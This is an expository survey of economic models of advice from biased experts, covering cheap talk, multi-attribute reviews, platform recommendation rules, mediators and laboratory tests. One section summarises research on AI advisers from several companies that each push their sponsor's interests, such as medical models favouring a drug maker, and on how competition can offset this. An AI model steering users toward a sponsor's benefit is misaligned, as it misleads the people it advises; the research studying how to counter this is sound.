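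Experts with opposed biases are more useful. Suppose one expert is an enthusiast with a bias of 0.1 and the other is a sceptic with a bias of −0.1. In one equilibrium, the enthusiast speaks first and says whether the quality is middling, meaning between 0.04 and 0.48. If it is, the user buys 0.26 and does not need the sceptic. Otherwise, the sceptic says whether the quality is very low or high, and the user buys 0.02 if it is very low and 0.74 if it is high.

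When a product's quality is 0.45, the enthusiast wants the user to buy 0.55 and so prefers a purchase of 0.74 to one of 0.26. But if the enthusiast denies that the product is middling, the sceptic gets to decide. The sceptic wants the user to buy 0.35 and so prefers 0.02 to 0.74. The enthusiast foresees this and says "middling", which leads the user to buy 0.26. At quality 0.48 and above, the sceptic no longer prefers 0.02 to 0.74, so the user buys 0.74. The user's typical error falls from 0.18 with either expert alone to 0.14 with both.

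This depends on the sceptic caring somewhat about the truth. Krishna and Morgan found that consulting two opposed experts helps unless both are extreme. If the enthusiast wanted the largest possible purchase and the sceptic the smallest, whatever the quality, they would argue the same way about every product, and the user could learn nothing about this one from their advice.

Krishna and Morgan also showed that a further round, in which the enthusiast may answer the sceptic, can reveal the exact quality, as long as the biases are not too large relative to the scale. Suppose the quality is 0.45, the enthusiast claims 0.7 and the sceptic replies that it is 0.45. If the enthusiast concedes, the user buys 0.45, and if the enthusiast insists, the user buys 0.7. The enthusiast wants 0.55, which is closer to 0.45, so the enthusiast concedes and the exaggeration fails. If the quality really were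 0.7, the enthusiast would want 0.8 and would insist, so the sceptic's false challenge would fail.

The user has to respond more strangely to smaller disagreements. If the enthusiast claims 0.5 and the sceptic says 0.45, the user has to buy 0.65, more than either figure, when the enthusiast insists. An enthusiast who knows that the sceptic is right is then just willing to concede. If the enthusiast is right and insists, the sceptic's objection leads to a larger purchase than silence would have.

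It is hard to see why a user would buy 0.65 when neither expert named that figure. Nobody insists in equilibrium, so the theory allows the user to draw any conclusion from insistence, including this convenient one. Battaglini objected to full revelation on a single scale for a similar reason. He proved that when two opposed experts report at the same time, full revelation is possible exactly when the sizes of their biases add up to no more than half the length of the scale, so 0.1 and −0.1 would qualify easily. But the user has to punish contradictory reports with choices that suit nobody. If experts make even very rare mistakes, contradictions arise by accident, the user has to interpret them sensibly, and at least one expert gains by distorting its report. Lu (2017), in *Coordination-free equilibria in cheap talk games*, also looked for equilibria that survive doubts about how accurately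 the experts observe the state. He found that full revelation is impossible however long the scale, although experts with small and opposite biases are still worth consulting.

Battaglini remarks that experts would be much easier to keep honest if the user could commit to responding to disagreement by making a choice that is bad for everyone. Users cannot commit to this because they will pick whatever looks best once they have heard the experts, but a platform can if it announces its rule in advance and sticks to it.

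### Products with two attributes

Most products have more than one attribute, which can help the user get honest advice from biased reviewers. Suppose someone buying a laptop has to decide how much processor power and how much battery capacity to pay for, each on a scale from 0 to 10. One reviewer has ties to a chip maker and wants the buyer to choose too much power, but has no stake in the battery. Another has ties to a battery maker and wants the buyer to choose too much battery capacity, but has no stake in the processor. The buyer should believe the chip maker's reviewer about the battery and the battery maker's reviewer about the power, because each is then advising on an attribute they have no reason to lie about.

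Battaglini's contribution was to show that this works even when both reviewers are biased about both attributes. Suppose the chip maker's reviewer wants the buyer to get 2 units more power and 1 unit more battery than is right, and the battery maker's reviewer wants 1 more and 2 more. The buyer asks each of them for a single number:

- the chip maker's reviewer for power + 2 × battery, which the buyer calls A;
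- the battery maker's reviewer for 2 × power + battery, which the buyer calls B.

The buyer then calculates power = (2B − A)/3 and battery = (2A − B)/3. If the right choice is 4 units of power and 5 of battery, honest answers are A = 14 and B = 13, and the formulas give 4 and 5.

If the chip maker's reviewer inflates A to 17, the buyer chooses 3 units of power and 7 of battery, but the reviewer wanted 6 and 6. The battery is 1 unit too high instead of 1 unit too low, and the power is 3 units too low instead of 2, so the lie leaves the reviewer worse off. Deflating A to 11 gives 5 and 3, which is just as bad. The question limits the reviewer to outcomes on a line at right angles to the bias, and the honest answer gives the reviewer the best outcome on that line. This depends only on the direction of the bias, so a reviewer with a hundred times the bias would answer just as honestly.

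The only condition is that the two reviewers' biases do not lie along the same line. If both reviewers wanted the same mixture of extra power and battery, or exactly opposite mixtures, the buyer would be asking them the same question and could not solve for two unknowns.

This equilibrium avoids the weaknesses of equilibria on a single scale. Neither number is used to check the other, so no pair of reports counts as a contradiction and the buyer never has to punish anyone. The equilibrium survives rare mistakes. When losses grow with the square of the distance, as they do here, the reviewers cannot gain by agreeing on their answers beforehand. They also do not need to know the full extent of each other's bias.

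However, the buyer must know the direction of both biases exactly, which is difficult where sellers pose as customers. The theorem still holds when the biases differ only slightly in direction, but reviewers' errors then have a larger effect in practice. If the two directions are about six degrees apart, an honest mistake by one reviewer shifts the buyer's choice roughly ten times as much as it would if the directions were at right angles.

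Ambrus and Takahashi (2008), in *Multi-sender cheap talk with restricted state spaces*, raised a different objection, that Battaglini's scales have no limits while real ones do. In their example a policymaker divides a fixed budget between education, the military and healthcare on the advice of a left-wing analyst, who favours education, and a right-wing analyst, who favours the military. Following Battaglini, the policymaker lets the right-wing analyst settle the education budget and the left-wing analyst the military one. If one of them lies, the two figures can add up to more than the whole budget. The laptop buyer has the same problem. If the right choice is 1 unit of power and 9 of battery, and the chip maker's reviewer inflates A by 6, the buyer calculates −1 unit of power and 13 of battery. The buyer must still respond to this impossible advice, and the response may make the lie worthwhile.

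Ambrus and Takahashi showed that the user can always learn the true state in some equilibrium if the sizes of the two biases add up to no more than half the greatest distance between any two possible states. The laptop reviewers meet this condition, since their biases add up to about 4.5 and half the diagonal of the square is about 7.1. If the biases are large and point in sufficiently different directions, full revelation is impossible. Ambrus and Takahashi also considered requiring that the user's conclusion not jump when the two reports differ slightly. If the possible states fill a region with a smooth edge, such as a disc, no fully revealing equilibrium meets this requirement, however small the biases are, unless they point in the same direction. Even without full revelation, the user can still learn something from two experts however large their biases become, unless those biases are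 exactly opposed, whereas a single expert's advice can become completely uninformative.

### Advice from several experts in the laboratory

Battaglini's scheme requires some sophistication from everyone, and two groups of economists have tested whether people have it. Lai, Lim and Wang (2015), in *An experimental analysis of multidimensional cheap talk*, reduced the problem to its simplest form, with two attributes that each had two possible values, making four possible states. Two participants knew the state and advised a third. Each adviser's interests conflicted with the receiver's overall but agreed with them on one attribute, and in equilibrium each adviser tells the truth about that attribute. A receiver who learns one attribute and guesses the other will name the right state about half the time if the two values are equally likely, while a receiver who learns both will always be right.

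An earlier version, *Experimental Implementations and Robustness of Fully Revealing Equilibria in Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (2011), reported that receivers identified the state significantly more often with two advisers than in a control game with one, as the theory predicts. But the 2015 article found that how much information the advisers conveyed depended on whether each adviser agreed with the receiver about an attribute and on how many different messages the advisers could send. In Lai and colleagues' 2014 draft, participants followed the equilibrium less closely when the experimenters removed the agreement on an attribute for some states.

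Vespa and Wilson (2016) tested the multi-attribute model in the laboratory in *Communication with multiple senders*. Participants reached full revelation in particular settings, but usually only part of the information was transmitted. Advisers exaggerated, much as one version of the equilibrium predicts. Receivers relied on rules of thumb that varied with the advisers' biases and were not always the best response to the advice.

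*Communication With Multiple Senders and Multiple Dimensions*, an earlier version of the study, locates the problem more precisely in how receivers combined the advice. The advisers supplied nearly enough information for full revelation, and receivers used almost all of it when the biases marked out one adviser as trustworthy from the start. When neither adviser was, receivers had to combine the messages across attributes, but they tended to treat each attribute as a separate decision. In the laptop example, the first case requires only believing the battery maker's reviewer about power, while the second requires solving two simultaneous equations. A platform's software could solve them for the user.

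Consulting two experts with opposing interests has also failed to help users in an experiment. Albertazzi, Ploner and Vaccari, in *Welfare and competition in expert advice markets*, compared one adviser with two equally informed advisers whose interests conflicted and who could misreport at a cost to themselves. Decision-makers learned no more from two advisers than from one, and in both cases they learned less than they would have in the most informative equilibrium. The competing advisers spent more on misreporting than they gained from it, which left the participants as a group worse off. Because misreporting was costly, the experiment does not test Krishna and Morgan's model directly, but it suggests that adding an expert with opposing interests may not give users more information.

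### Several AI advisers, none of them aligned with the user

In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026, first released in 2025) apply similar reasoning to a user who consults AI models from several companies, each of which wants something different from the user's decision. They ask when the user can do as well as with a single adviser that wanted exactly what the user wants.

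Their condition concerns the advisers as a group. Let u(a, s) be the user's payoff from action a in state s, and U₁, U₂ and so on the advisers' payoffs, all between 0 and 1. There must be weights wᵢ, none negative and adding up to 1, and a constant c such that

|Σ wᵢ · Uᵢ(a, s) + c − u(a, s)| ≤ ε

for every action and every state. Some weighted mix of the advisers' preferences, in other words, comes within ε of the user's. Their example is a doctor who consults several medical models, each sponsored by a drug company. Every model wants the patient to recover, and every model also wants the doctor to prescribe its sponsor's drug. One sponsor's sale is another's loss, so these commercial interests cancel in the average and what remains is the patient's recovery.

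The enthusiast and the sceptic satisfy the condition exactly. The average of (y − θ − 0.1)² and (y − θ + 0.1)² is (y − θ)² + 0.01, which is the user's loss plus a constant. Two enthusiasts do not satisfy it, because no average of two upward biases is zero. The laptop reviewers do not satisfy it either. Their biases point in different directions, which is enough for Battaglini's questions to elicit the truth, but they do not cancel out.

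In any equilibrium, each adviser could switch to the conversation that a perfectly aligned adviser would hold. If the outcome of the switch is the same whichever adviser makes it, the weighted average of the advisers' gains is within 2ε of the user's gain. So if the user would gain more than 2ε, at least one adviser would gain too and would already have switched. The user therefore gets within 2ε of what a perfectly aligned adviser would provide in every equilibrium. In the doctor's case, if every model just praised its sponsor's drug and the doctor chose one by habit, the sponsor of a neglected drug would gain by telling the truth about which patients it suits.

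Collina and colleagues prove this in three settings.

1. The user talks to every adviser and responds optimally. The bound holds if a perfectly aligned adviser could have led the user to exactly the right action.
2. The user always reports their current beliefs honestly, and picks better-looking options more often without always picking the best. The aligned adviser now needs only to convey roughly what each option is worth. This is possible if what the user knows and what the advisers know overlap, so that learning one makes the other less valuable. The bound gains two further errors. One comes from the user's imperfect estimates and shrinks as the conversation lengthens. The other comes from the user's not always picking the best option, and a longer conversation does not reduce it.
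3. The user tries out all the advisers, chooses the one that serves them best on average and uses only that one. The 2ε bound then holds with no assumption about how the information is distributed, though the advisers must still care what the user does when the user has chosen a competitor.

The guarantee in the second setting is very loose. With two options, the theorem guarantees that the error in the user's estimates is at most 0.1, with 95% probability, only after about 120 trillion rounds of conversation. Real conversations may settle far sooner.

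Unlike the cheap-talk models above, all three results assume that the companies commit to their advisers' behaviour in advance, by training and releasing a model, and that the user knows how each adviser behaves. This is persuasion with commitment, and it explains why the enthusiast and the sceptic would reveal everything in any equilibrium if each had to fix a rule for disclosing the quality beforehand. Without commitment, they left the user with a typical error of 0.14.

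Whether real models satisfy the condition is an empirical question. They might if companies all aim at the user's preferences but miss in different ways, so that their errors average out. By the paper's calculation, if the errors are independent and there are ten actions and ten states, about 415 advisers are enough to come within 0.1 with 95% probability. But companies that train on much the same data probably make many of the same errors, and adding advisers does not average those away.

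The paper also tests the condition on data. OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini scored 1,000 moral scenarios under a prompt that stood in for the user, and then under 100 reworded versions that stood in for imperfect advisers. The best weighted mix of the 100 had about 52% less squared error than the best single adviser. On film ratings, where the target was the average rating given by real viewers, the reduction was 71%. A plain average did worse than the best single adviser on the films, so the weights matter. On opinion polls, mixtures of nine language models came closer to individual respondents' answers than any one model did. These tests measure average error, whereas the condition limits the largest error over all actions and states, which is stricter. In the moral scenarios, the simulated user and advisers were also the same model under different instructions.

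Simulations of the third setting used small games with three to five states, three to nine actions and up to six advisers. Each adviser began with the disclosure rule that suited it best, and the user picked the most useful one. The other advisers then took turns offering a rule that both they and the user preferred, until none could. The user's payoff never fell below the theoretical bound, even in the worst equilibrium, and in a few cases it equaled the bound. In most of the games, going from one adviser to two brought a significant improvement.

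The theory still assumes that the user understands every adviser's behaviour well enough to draw the right inference from each answer, and Vespa and Wilson's participants fell short of this. It also assumes that the advisers reach an equilibrium, which Collina and colleagues acknowledge is hard to compute even in simpler games. They add that AI systems that remember their users and adapt over time may stop behaving like advisers with fixed rules, in which case models of cheap talk could describe them better.

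## Two experts reporting to one platform

A platform, unlike a user, can commit in advance to how it will respond when two experts contradict each other. Arieli and colleagues (2022) identified exactly which rules this makes possible when both experts know the state and the user has only two options. Whether the experts report honestly depends only on which outcome each wants in each state, not on how strongly they want it or how likely each state is.

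### Which rules two experts will support

If the platform handles conflicting reports suitably, two experts will report truthfully under a rule r exactly when r meets this condition:

if one expert wants a purchase in state A and the other wants no purchase in state B, then r(A) ≥ r(B).

The condition applies to every pair of states, with the experts in either role, and counts only strict preferences. The experts' incentives place no other limit on the rule. The only remaining constraint is the user's obedience, which holds when the rule gives the user at least the no-information payoff.

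To see why the condition is necessary, we can write the platform's full rule as a table with one cell for each pair of reports. Each cell holds the probability that the platform recommends buying.

| | Expert 2 reports A | Expert 2 reports B |
|---|---|---|
| **Expert 1 reports A** | r(A) | u |
| **Expert 1 reports B** | t | r(B) |

Suppose expert 1 wants a purchase in A and expert 2 wants none in B. If the state is A, an honest expert 2 reports A, and expert 1 chooses between the two cells in the left-hand column. Expert 1 wants the higher probability, so honesty requires r(A) ≥ t. If the state is B, an honest expert 1 reports B, and expert 2 chooses between the two cells in the bottom row. Expert 2 wants the lower probability, so honesty requires t ≥ r(B), and therefore r(A) ≥ r(B). When expert 1 reports B and expert 2 reports A, the platform cannot tell whether the state is A and expert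 1 is lying, or the state is B and expert 2 is lying, so the same t has to deter both lies.

The condition is also sufficient, because whenever it holds the platform can choose a suitable response to every pair of conflicting reports. Suppose expert 1 reports x and expert 2 reports y. Either the state is y and expert 1 lied, or it is x and expert 2 lied.

| What expert 1 wants in y | What expert 2 wants in x | Probability of recommending a purchase |
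|---|---|---|
| Purchase | Purchase | 0 |
| No purchase | No purchase | 1 |
| Purchase | No purchase | halfway between r(x) and r(y) |
| No purchase | Purchase | halfway between r(x) and r(y) |

When both possible liars would have wanted the same outcome, the platform does the opposite. When they would have wanted different outcomes, the condition orders r(x) and r(y) so that a compromise works. In the third row, for example, it guarantees r(y) ≥ r(x). The halfway figure is then no higher than r(y), so expert 1 cannot gain a purchase by lying, and no lower than r(x), so expert 2 cannot prevent one by lying.

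Arieli and colleagues treat an indifferent expert as wanting the purchase. This can put a halfway value in a cell of the platform's table, which gives the other expert a reason to lie. The theorem still holds, because an indifferent expert doesn't need to be deterred from lying, and the platform can deter the other by setting that cell to 0 or 1.

### Two marketers, and a marketer with a rival

Suppose two marketers both want a sale whether the product is good or bad. Neither ever wants to prevent a purchase, so the condition never applies and the platform can use the ideal rule, which recommends buying when both say "good" and recommends against buying when they disagree. If one marketer calls a bad product good while the other reports truthfully, they disagree and the sale does not happen. The user gets 0.5, the full value of knowing the state, even though either marketer's report would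 be worthless as the only source.

Honesty is fragile here, however, because a marketer who lies about a bad product loses nothing, as it wouldn't have sold anyway, and gains a sale if the other marketer also lies. The platform can penalize a lone lie by recommending a few bad products. Setting r(bad) = 0.1 means that a marketer who lies alone gives up a 10% chance of a sale, but it also lowers the user's welfare to 0.35. The rule still fails if both marketers always say "good".

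If a rival who never wants a sale replaces one marketer, the platform has to give the same recommendation for good and bad products, and the user learns nothing. The marketer wants a purchase when the product is good and the rival wants none when it is bad, so r(good) ≥ r(bad). But the marketer also wants a purchase when the product is bad, and the rival wants none when it is good, so r(bad) ≥ r(good), and the two must be equal. If the marketer says "good" and the rival says "bad", any response favors one of them, and that one may be lying.

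These rules work only if the platform knows each expert's motives. If one of the two supposed marketers secretly works for a competitor, that person can report every good product as bad. Each disagreement blocks a sale, so the user gains nothing, as if there were no platform. The opposite mistake is worse. If the platform believes that both experts are rivals of the seller, it recommends a purchase whenever they disagree, to deter them from lying. A marketer posing as a rival can then get every bad product recommended, and a user who keeps following the advice loses 1 on average.

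### Why like-minded experts help here

Krishna and Morgan found that when experts advise a decision maker directly, a second expert is useless if both lean the same way and useful if they lean in opposite directions. When experts report to a platform instead, a second expert is useful only if both lean the same way.

Suppose quality takes many evenly spaced values between 0 and 1, and the user's payoff from buying is the quality minus 0.5. An enthusiast wants a sale whenever quality is above 0.4. With two such enthusiasts, the platform can recommend exactly the products with quality above 0.5, which is ideal for the user. If one of them exaggerates the quality of a product at 0.45, the reports conflict and the platform recommends against buying.

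If the platform pairs the enthusiast with a sceptic who wants a sale only above 0.6, the two disagree about every product between 0.4 and 0.6, so the platform must treat all of those alike. It can still recommend everything above 0.6 and nothing below 0.4, which gives the user 96% of the value of full information, the same as with either expert alone.

Two differences from direct advice explain the reversal. Krishna and Morgan's experts speak in turn, so one enthusiast can go along with the other's exaggeration, whereas the platform collects sealed reports. Their user also chooses an amount, which leaves room for compromises and threats between the enthusiast's favourite and the sceptic's. With a yes-or-no choice, the enthusiast's gain is the sceptic's loss wherever they disagree, and the platform has no third option that both dislike. The theorem matches their result for opposed experts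 with extreme biases, who convey nothing in either setting.

### Six states, and who gets what

Arieli and colleagues illustrate the theorem with six equally likely states and two experts who want the same thing. Each expert receives 1 if the user does what they want and 0 otherwise.

| State | User's payoff from buying / not buying | Experts want | Best rule for the user | Best rule for the experts | Experts' best with commitment |
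|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 / 2 | no sale | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 / 0 | sale | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 / 1.9 | sale | 0 | 10/19 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 / 2.1 | sale | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 / 0 | no sale | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 2 / 0 | no sale | 0 | 0 | 0.45 |
| User's average payoff | | | 7/6 | 1 | 1 |
| Each expert's average payoff | | | 2/3 | 43/57 ≈ 0.754 | 91/120 ≈ 0.758 |

A user with no advice does best by never buying, which gives an expected payoff of (2 + 1.9 + 2.1)/6 = 1, compared with 4/6 for always buying. A user who knew the state would get (2 + 1 + 1.9 + 2.1 + 1 + 2)/6 = 10/6.

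One expert alone cannot help the user. The expert will always make whichever report gives the best chance of the expert's preferred outcome, so the platform has to treat states 2, 3 and 4 alike, and states 1, 5 and 6 alike. Compared with never buying, recommending a purchase in the first group changes the user's total over the six states by 1 − 1.9 − 2.1 = −3, and recommending one in the second group changes it by −2 + 1 + 2 = 1. The platform cannot recommend buying more often in the second group than in the first, so any rule that ever recommends buying loses money for the user. The user therefore never buys, and the expert gets 1/2.

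If the user always did what the two experts wanted, the user's payoff would average only 3/6, and the user would stop listening. To bring the average up to 1, the experts must make concessions that raise the user's payoffs by 3 in total. The experts lose the same amount from a full concession in any one state, but the user gains 2.1 in state 4, 2 in state 6, 1.9 in state 3 and 1 in state 5.

Experts who could commit to a disclosure policy would make the most valuable concessions first, giving up all of state 4 and 45% of state 6. They would lose 1.45 out of 6, which leaves 4.55/6 = 91/120. Without commitment this fails, because the experts want a sale in state 4 and none in state 6, while the rule recommends buying with probability 0 in state 4 and 0.45 in state 6. If one expert reported 4 and the other 6, the platform could not deter both possible lies, because it would have to recommend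 buying with probability at most 0 to deter a false report of 6 and at least 0.45 to deter a false report of 4.

The best rule that survives comes from a short search. Pick a dividing level between 0 and 1. States where the experts want a sale must stay at or above it, and states where they want none must stay at or below it. Start from the experts' wishes and move states towards the level, most valuable concession first, until the user's average reaches 1. In this example three levels are worth comparing:

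- at level 0, the experts give up state 4 and 9/19 of state 3, and keep 0.754;
- at level 1/2, states 4, 6 and 3 all move to 1/2, and the experts keep 0.75;
- at level 1, the user buys in states 5 and 6 as well, and the experts keep 0.667.

Arieli and colleagues prove that the best level is always on a list about as long as the list of states, so finding it is mostly a matter of sorting. A similar search finds the best rule for either expert when their interests differ. In this example, the gap between the platform's best rule and commitment is about half a percent. Arieli and colleagues leave open how large it can be in other examples.

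When the experts cannot have everything they want, the rule that is best for them gives the user a payoff of exactly 1, the same as with no advice. If the user got more than that, there would be room to move the rule a little further in the experts' favour.

### The best rule for the user

Finding the user's best rule is easier. If nobody is indifferent, one of these four is always best:

- do whatever expert 1 wants;
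- do whatever expert 2 wants;
- buy only when the user and both experts would all want the purchase;
- buy unless the user and both experts would all want no purchase.

The user's payoff is linear in each recommendation probability, so the platform never needs to randomise. Where all three agree, it recommends what they agree on. Elsewhere, the theorem requires it to make the same recommendation whenever the experts disagree in the same way. A product that both experts want sold must be at least as likely to be recommended as any other, and one that neither wants sold must be no more likely than any other. Only six patterns satisfy these requirements, and two of them are never better for the user than one of the others.

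In the six-state example, the user gets 1/2 by doing what the experts want, 1 by buying unless everyone is against it, and 7/6 by buying only when everyone is in favour, which happens only in state 2. This last rule gives the user a quarter of what full information would add. The experts gain too, getting 2/3 instead of the 1/2 they would get if the user never bought.

Any rule on this list also works without a platform, provided that the experts speak to the user privately and at the same time. Under the third rule, each expert says "yes" or "no" and the user buys only after two yeses. A lie by one expert can then block a purchase that both experts want, but it cannot cause a purchase. Honest experts never disagree, so the user can reasonably treat disagreement as a bad sign. With two fully informed experts and a yes-or-no choice, a platform therefore cannot raise the user's best achievable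 payoff.

The platform matters when a rule depends on hiding information from the user. The experts' best rule recommends buying in state 3 about half the time, but a user who heard both experts report state 3 would refuse. The platform can keep the reports private and show only "buy", which the user accepts because the state is usually 2 when the platform recommends buying. The platform also matters when the experts actually disagree, because a user who suspects an innocent mistake may not respond as the rule requires.

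### Replacing the platform with private talk

Even a rule with hidden randomness may not need a trusted party. *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory* (Abraham, Dolev and colleagues, 2006) showed that private channels can replace a mediator if the participants have a punishment, a way of behaving that leaves any cheater worse off than honest play would. Two marketers and a user can punish cheating if the user refuses to buy and the marketers stop saying anything informative. A cheating marketer then loses the sales of good products, and a cheating user loses the advice.

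The method has to stop participants from learning what everyone else knows and then withholding their own information. Each participant holds one piece of a secret, and the pieces reveal it only when combined. The participants exchange pieces over many rounds, most of which contain a dummy, and nobody knows in advance which round is real. Anyone who withholds a piece in a dummy round ends the exchange and learns nothing. Suppose a participant values everyone learning the secret at 1, learning it alone at 4, and nobody learning it at 0. Withholding brings no expected gain if at most one round in four is real, so the exchange takes about four rounds on average.

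With four or more participants and no collusion, private talk can replace a mediator without any punishment and within a fixed number of rounds. Abraham, Dolev and Halpern (2007) proved in *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators* that with three participants, such as two experts and a user, neither avoiding punishment nor fixing the number of rounds is possible in general. Three participants who have a punishment available can still replace the mediator with a conversation of unlimited length, which ends quickly on average. A fixed limit would not work because the threat of punishment stops being effective at some point before the end. If the three can broadcast, so that everybody hears the same message, they can come as close as they like to the mediator's result without a punishment.

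These limits apply to the hardest cases, and the two marketers' simple rule needs only one round. For most shoppers, the practical obstacle is probably effort. Abraham and colleagues also acknowledge that private talk shifts the problem of trust to the channels, which everyone must now rely on to be secure.

### What a go-between can do with one expert

With one expert and a yes-or-no choice, a platform adds nothing to direct advice. It can vary its recommendation only between states where the expert wants different choices, and if the user is better off when the platform partly follows the expert's wishes, the user is also better off following the expert completely. A platform becomes useful when the user has more options or when there are several users, because it can then pass on a less precise version of what the expert says.

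*The Bounds of Mediated Communication* (Corrao and Dai, 2026) gives the example of a seller whose software suits either general users or specialists. The potential buyers are two general users and one specialist. The software costs 1/3 and is worth 1 to the right kind of buyer and nothing to the wrong kind, so people buy if they are at least one-third sure that it suits them. There is a 20% chance that it suits specialists. Without further information, only the two general users buy, and direct talk cannot get the seller more than two sales.

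A platform that cannot check the seller's report can do better with three messages:

| Seller's report | Platform says "general users" | Platform says "could be either" | Platform says "specialists" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suits general users | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Suits specialists | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

After "could be either", the chance that the software suits specialists is exactly one third, and all three people buy. "General users" leads to two sales and "specialists" to one. The seller expects 2⅓ sales from either report and so has no reason to lie. The scheme is credible because it includes the message "specialists", which leads to the fewest sales. Without that message, the seller would always report that the software suits specialists. In the lemons example, more confidence in the product never loses the marketer a sale, so a go-between cannot help.

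If the platform could verify the reports, the seller could reach 2.6 sales. Corrao and Dai prove that when an expert's preferences do not depend on the state and verified reports would give the expert a higher payoff than direct talk, a platform that has to take the expert's word cannot match that payoff. Users may still be better off without verification. In this example, the seller's best policy with verified reports leaves buyers no better off than silence, while the platform's three messages help both kinds of buyer a little.

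A go-between can also help with a yes-or-no choice if lying costs the expert something. In Whitmeyer (2020), *Bayesian Elicitation*, a company's chief operating officer has to decide whether to close a branch that is viable with probability 2/3. The branch manager always wants it kept open, but investing in new equipment is the right decision for the manager only if the branch is viable. If the officer can see the investment, managers make the same choice whether or not the branch is viable, to avoid revealing a failing one, and the officer is right 2/3 of the time. If a neutral middle manager sees it instead, the middle manager can report "fine" after an investment, and "fine" or "bad" with equal probability after none. A manager with a failing branch is then willing not to invest, since the branch stays open half the time. The officer is right 5/6 of the time, despite seeing less. A platform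 may be able to do something similar with reviews that cost something to fake, such as those that require a purchase.

Platforms also collect reports from sellers who compete with each other and set their own prices. Dai and Merotto, in their November 2026 paper, ask when an intermediary can pass useful information between such firms. If each firm's secret is its cost, the intermediary never can, whatever the distribution of costs. A high-cost firm wants to charge more but earns less on each extra customer, so it gains less when its rivals raise their prices. The rewards that would keep it honest are incompatible with the prices that firms want to set. If the secret is demand, the intermediary can pass useful information if and only if the weakest possible demand is far enough below the average. A firm that admits to weak demand faces lower prices from its rivals, but it sometimes learns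 that all of them have weak demand too. Firms never lose from this arrangement, although whenever sharing could raise their total profit, they earn less than they would if nobody could lie. The same assurance doesn't extend to their customers, and regulators have scrutinized software that pools competitors' data to recommend prices.

### Mediated advice in the laboratory

In *Mediated Talk*, Blume, Lai and Lim (2019) tested whether people can use a go-between of this kind. Their experiment had two equally likely states, s and t, and the user had three options.

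| | Option suited to s | Option suited to t | Safe option |
|---|---|---|---|
| State s: expert's payoff, user's payoff | 110, 120 | 10, 0 | 60, 100 |
| State t: expert's payoff, user's payoff | 80, 0 | 10, 120 | 130, 90 |

When the expert talks directly to the user, an expert in state t would rather claim s than admit the truth. The user therefore learns nothing and takes the safe option, which gives each of them 95 on average. The mediator in the experiment always passed on the message "t" but replaced half of the "s" messages with "t". A user who hears "s" then knows the state is s, while a user who hears "t" still faces a one-in-three chance of s, so the safe option is best. An expert in state t can now be honest without being worse off. In theory, the expert's average rises to 107.5 and the user's to 100.

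The 456 participants, students in Hong Kong, played 60 rounds each. In the last ten rounds, experts in state t told the truth 75% of the time with the mediator and 12% without. The mediator raised experts' average from 80.9 to 85.8 points and users' from 85.6 to 90.4, but users could have had 95 by always taking the safe option. After hearing "t" from the mediator, 23% of users chose the option suited to t, which is a mistake whatever they believed about the experts. Blume and colleagues suggest that about a fifth of participants behaved as though there were no mediator. A real platform may have the same problem with readers who take a blurred score at face value.

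The 2019 draft found that the wording of the messages made no difference, but the published version, Blume, Lai and Lim (2023), *Mediated talk*, reports that it can. Mediation improved the flow of information with several vocabularies that fitted the mechanism. It failed to do so with one that did not fit, although most standard theories predicted that it would work there too.

Other experiments have also found more honesty but smaller benefits than theory predicts. In *Mediating conflict in the lab*, by Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila, two people with private information about their own strength negotiated over a resource, either directly or through a mediator. The mediator made their messages more truthful but did not make a peaceful settlement more likely, according to an overview by Blume, Lai and Lim (2024), also called *Mediated Talk*. The overview also describes a whistleblowing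 experiment by Chassang and Zehnder, in which a neutral go-between improved the information that reached the organisation, as theory predicted.

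## Three or more experts, and groups that lie together

When two experts contradict each other, a platform cannot tell which of them is lying. A third expert who also knows the state solves this problem, as long as the experts act alone. The platform asks all three for the state, takes the answer that at least two give, and recommends whatever its rule prescribes for that state. An expert who lies while the other two are honest is outvoted, so the recommendation stays the same.

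Arieli and colleagues proved that with three or more fully informed experts acting alone, a platform can implement a recommendation rule exactly when the rule gives the user at least the no-information payoff. No expert is pivotal in this case, meaning that changing one report would not change the recommendation. Experts therefore gain nothing by lying, whatever they want the user to do, and obedience is the only remaining constraint.

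The user learned nothing from a marketer and a rival, for example. Adding a second marketer raises user welfare to 0.5, the full value of knowing the state. In the six-state example, a third expert raises the user's best average payoff from 7/6 to 10/6. With three experts, the platform could also favour them by using the rule they would choose if they could commit, which two experts could not support. The experts have no bargaining power, because no single expert can spoil a rule they dislike.

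The user's best rule does not require a platform. *A Case for Competition in Information Provision* (Sanesi and Vaccari, 2026) studies news sources that bear a cost for misreporting, which rises with the size of the lie. With three or more sources, full honesty is an equilibrium if readers believe the common report whenever all but one of the sources agree. A source that lies alone then bears the cost without changing what readers believe.

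### Why the honest outcome is fragile

Because lying carries no penalty, honesty is only an equilibrium here, not a dominant strategy, which would be best whatever the other experts did. Arieli and colleagues informally call it dominant, but their formal condition requires only an equilibrium.

The difference matters a lot with three marketers and a majority rule. As with two marketers, a marketer never does worse by calling a bad product "good" than by being honest, and here the lie secures the sale whenever the other two disagree.

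If all three reason this way, the platform recommends every product, and a user who follows its advice loses 1 on average. No marketer has a reason to return to honesty, since one honest report among three changes nothing. Lying by all three is thus a second equilibrium, which rests on the same arithmetic as the honest one and doesn't require the marketers to communicate.

No rule removes this equilibrium when every expert is a marketer. Under any rule, some combination of reports gives the highest chance of a recommendation. If the marketers send that combination for every product, good or bad, none of them can gain by sending a different report.

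Mechanisms can do better when some experts are impartial. *Picking the winners* (Amoros, 2013) considers jurors who all know which contestants deserve to win but may be biased. Making honesty a dominant strategy requires at least one totally impartial juror, and the organiser needs some idea of who that is. For every equilibrium to select the deserving winners, it is enough that some jurors favour neither contestant in each pair, though the organiser again needs information about who they are. When honest opinions differ, no mechanism can in general guarantee the majority's honest choice in every equilibrium, according to *Majoritarian aggregation and Nash implementation of experts' opinions* (Amoros, 2018).

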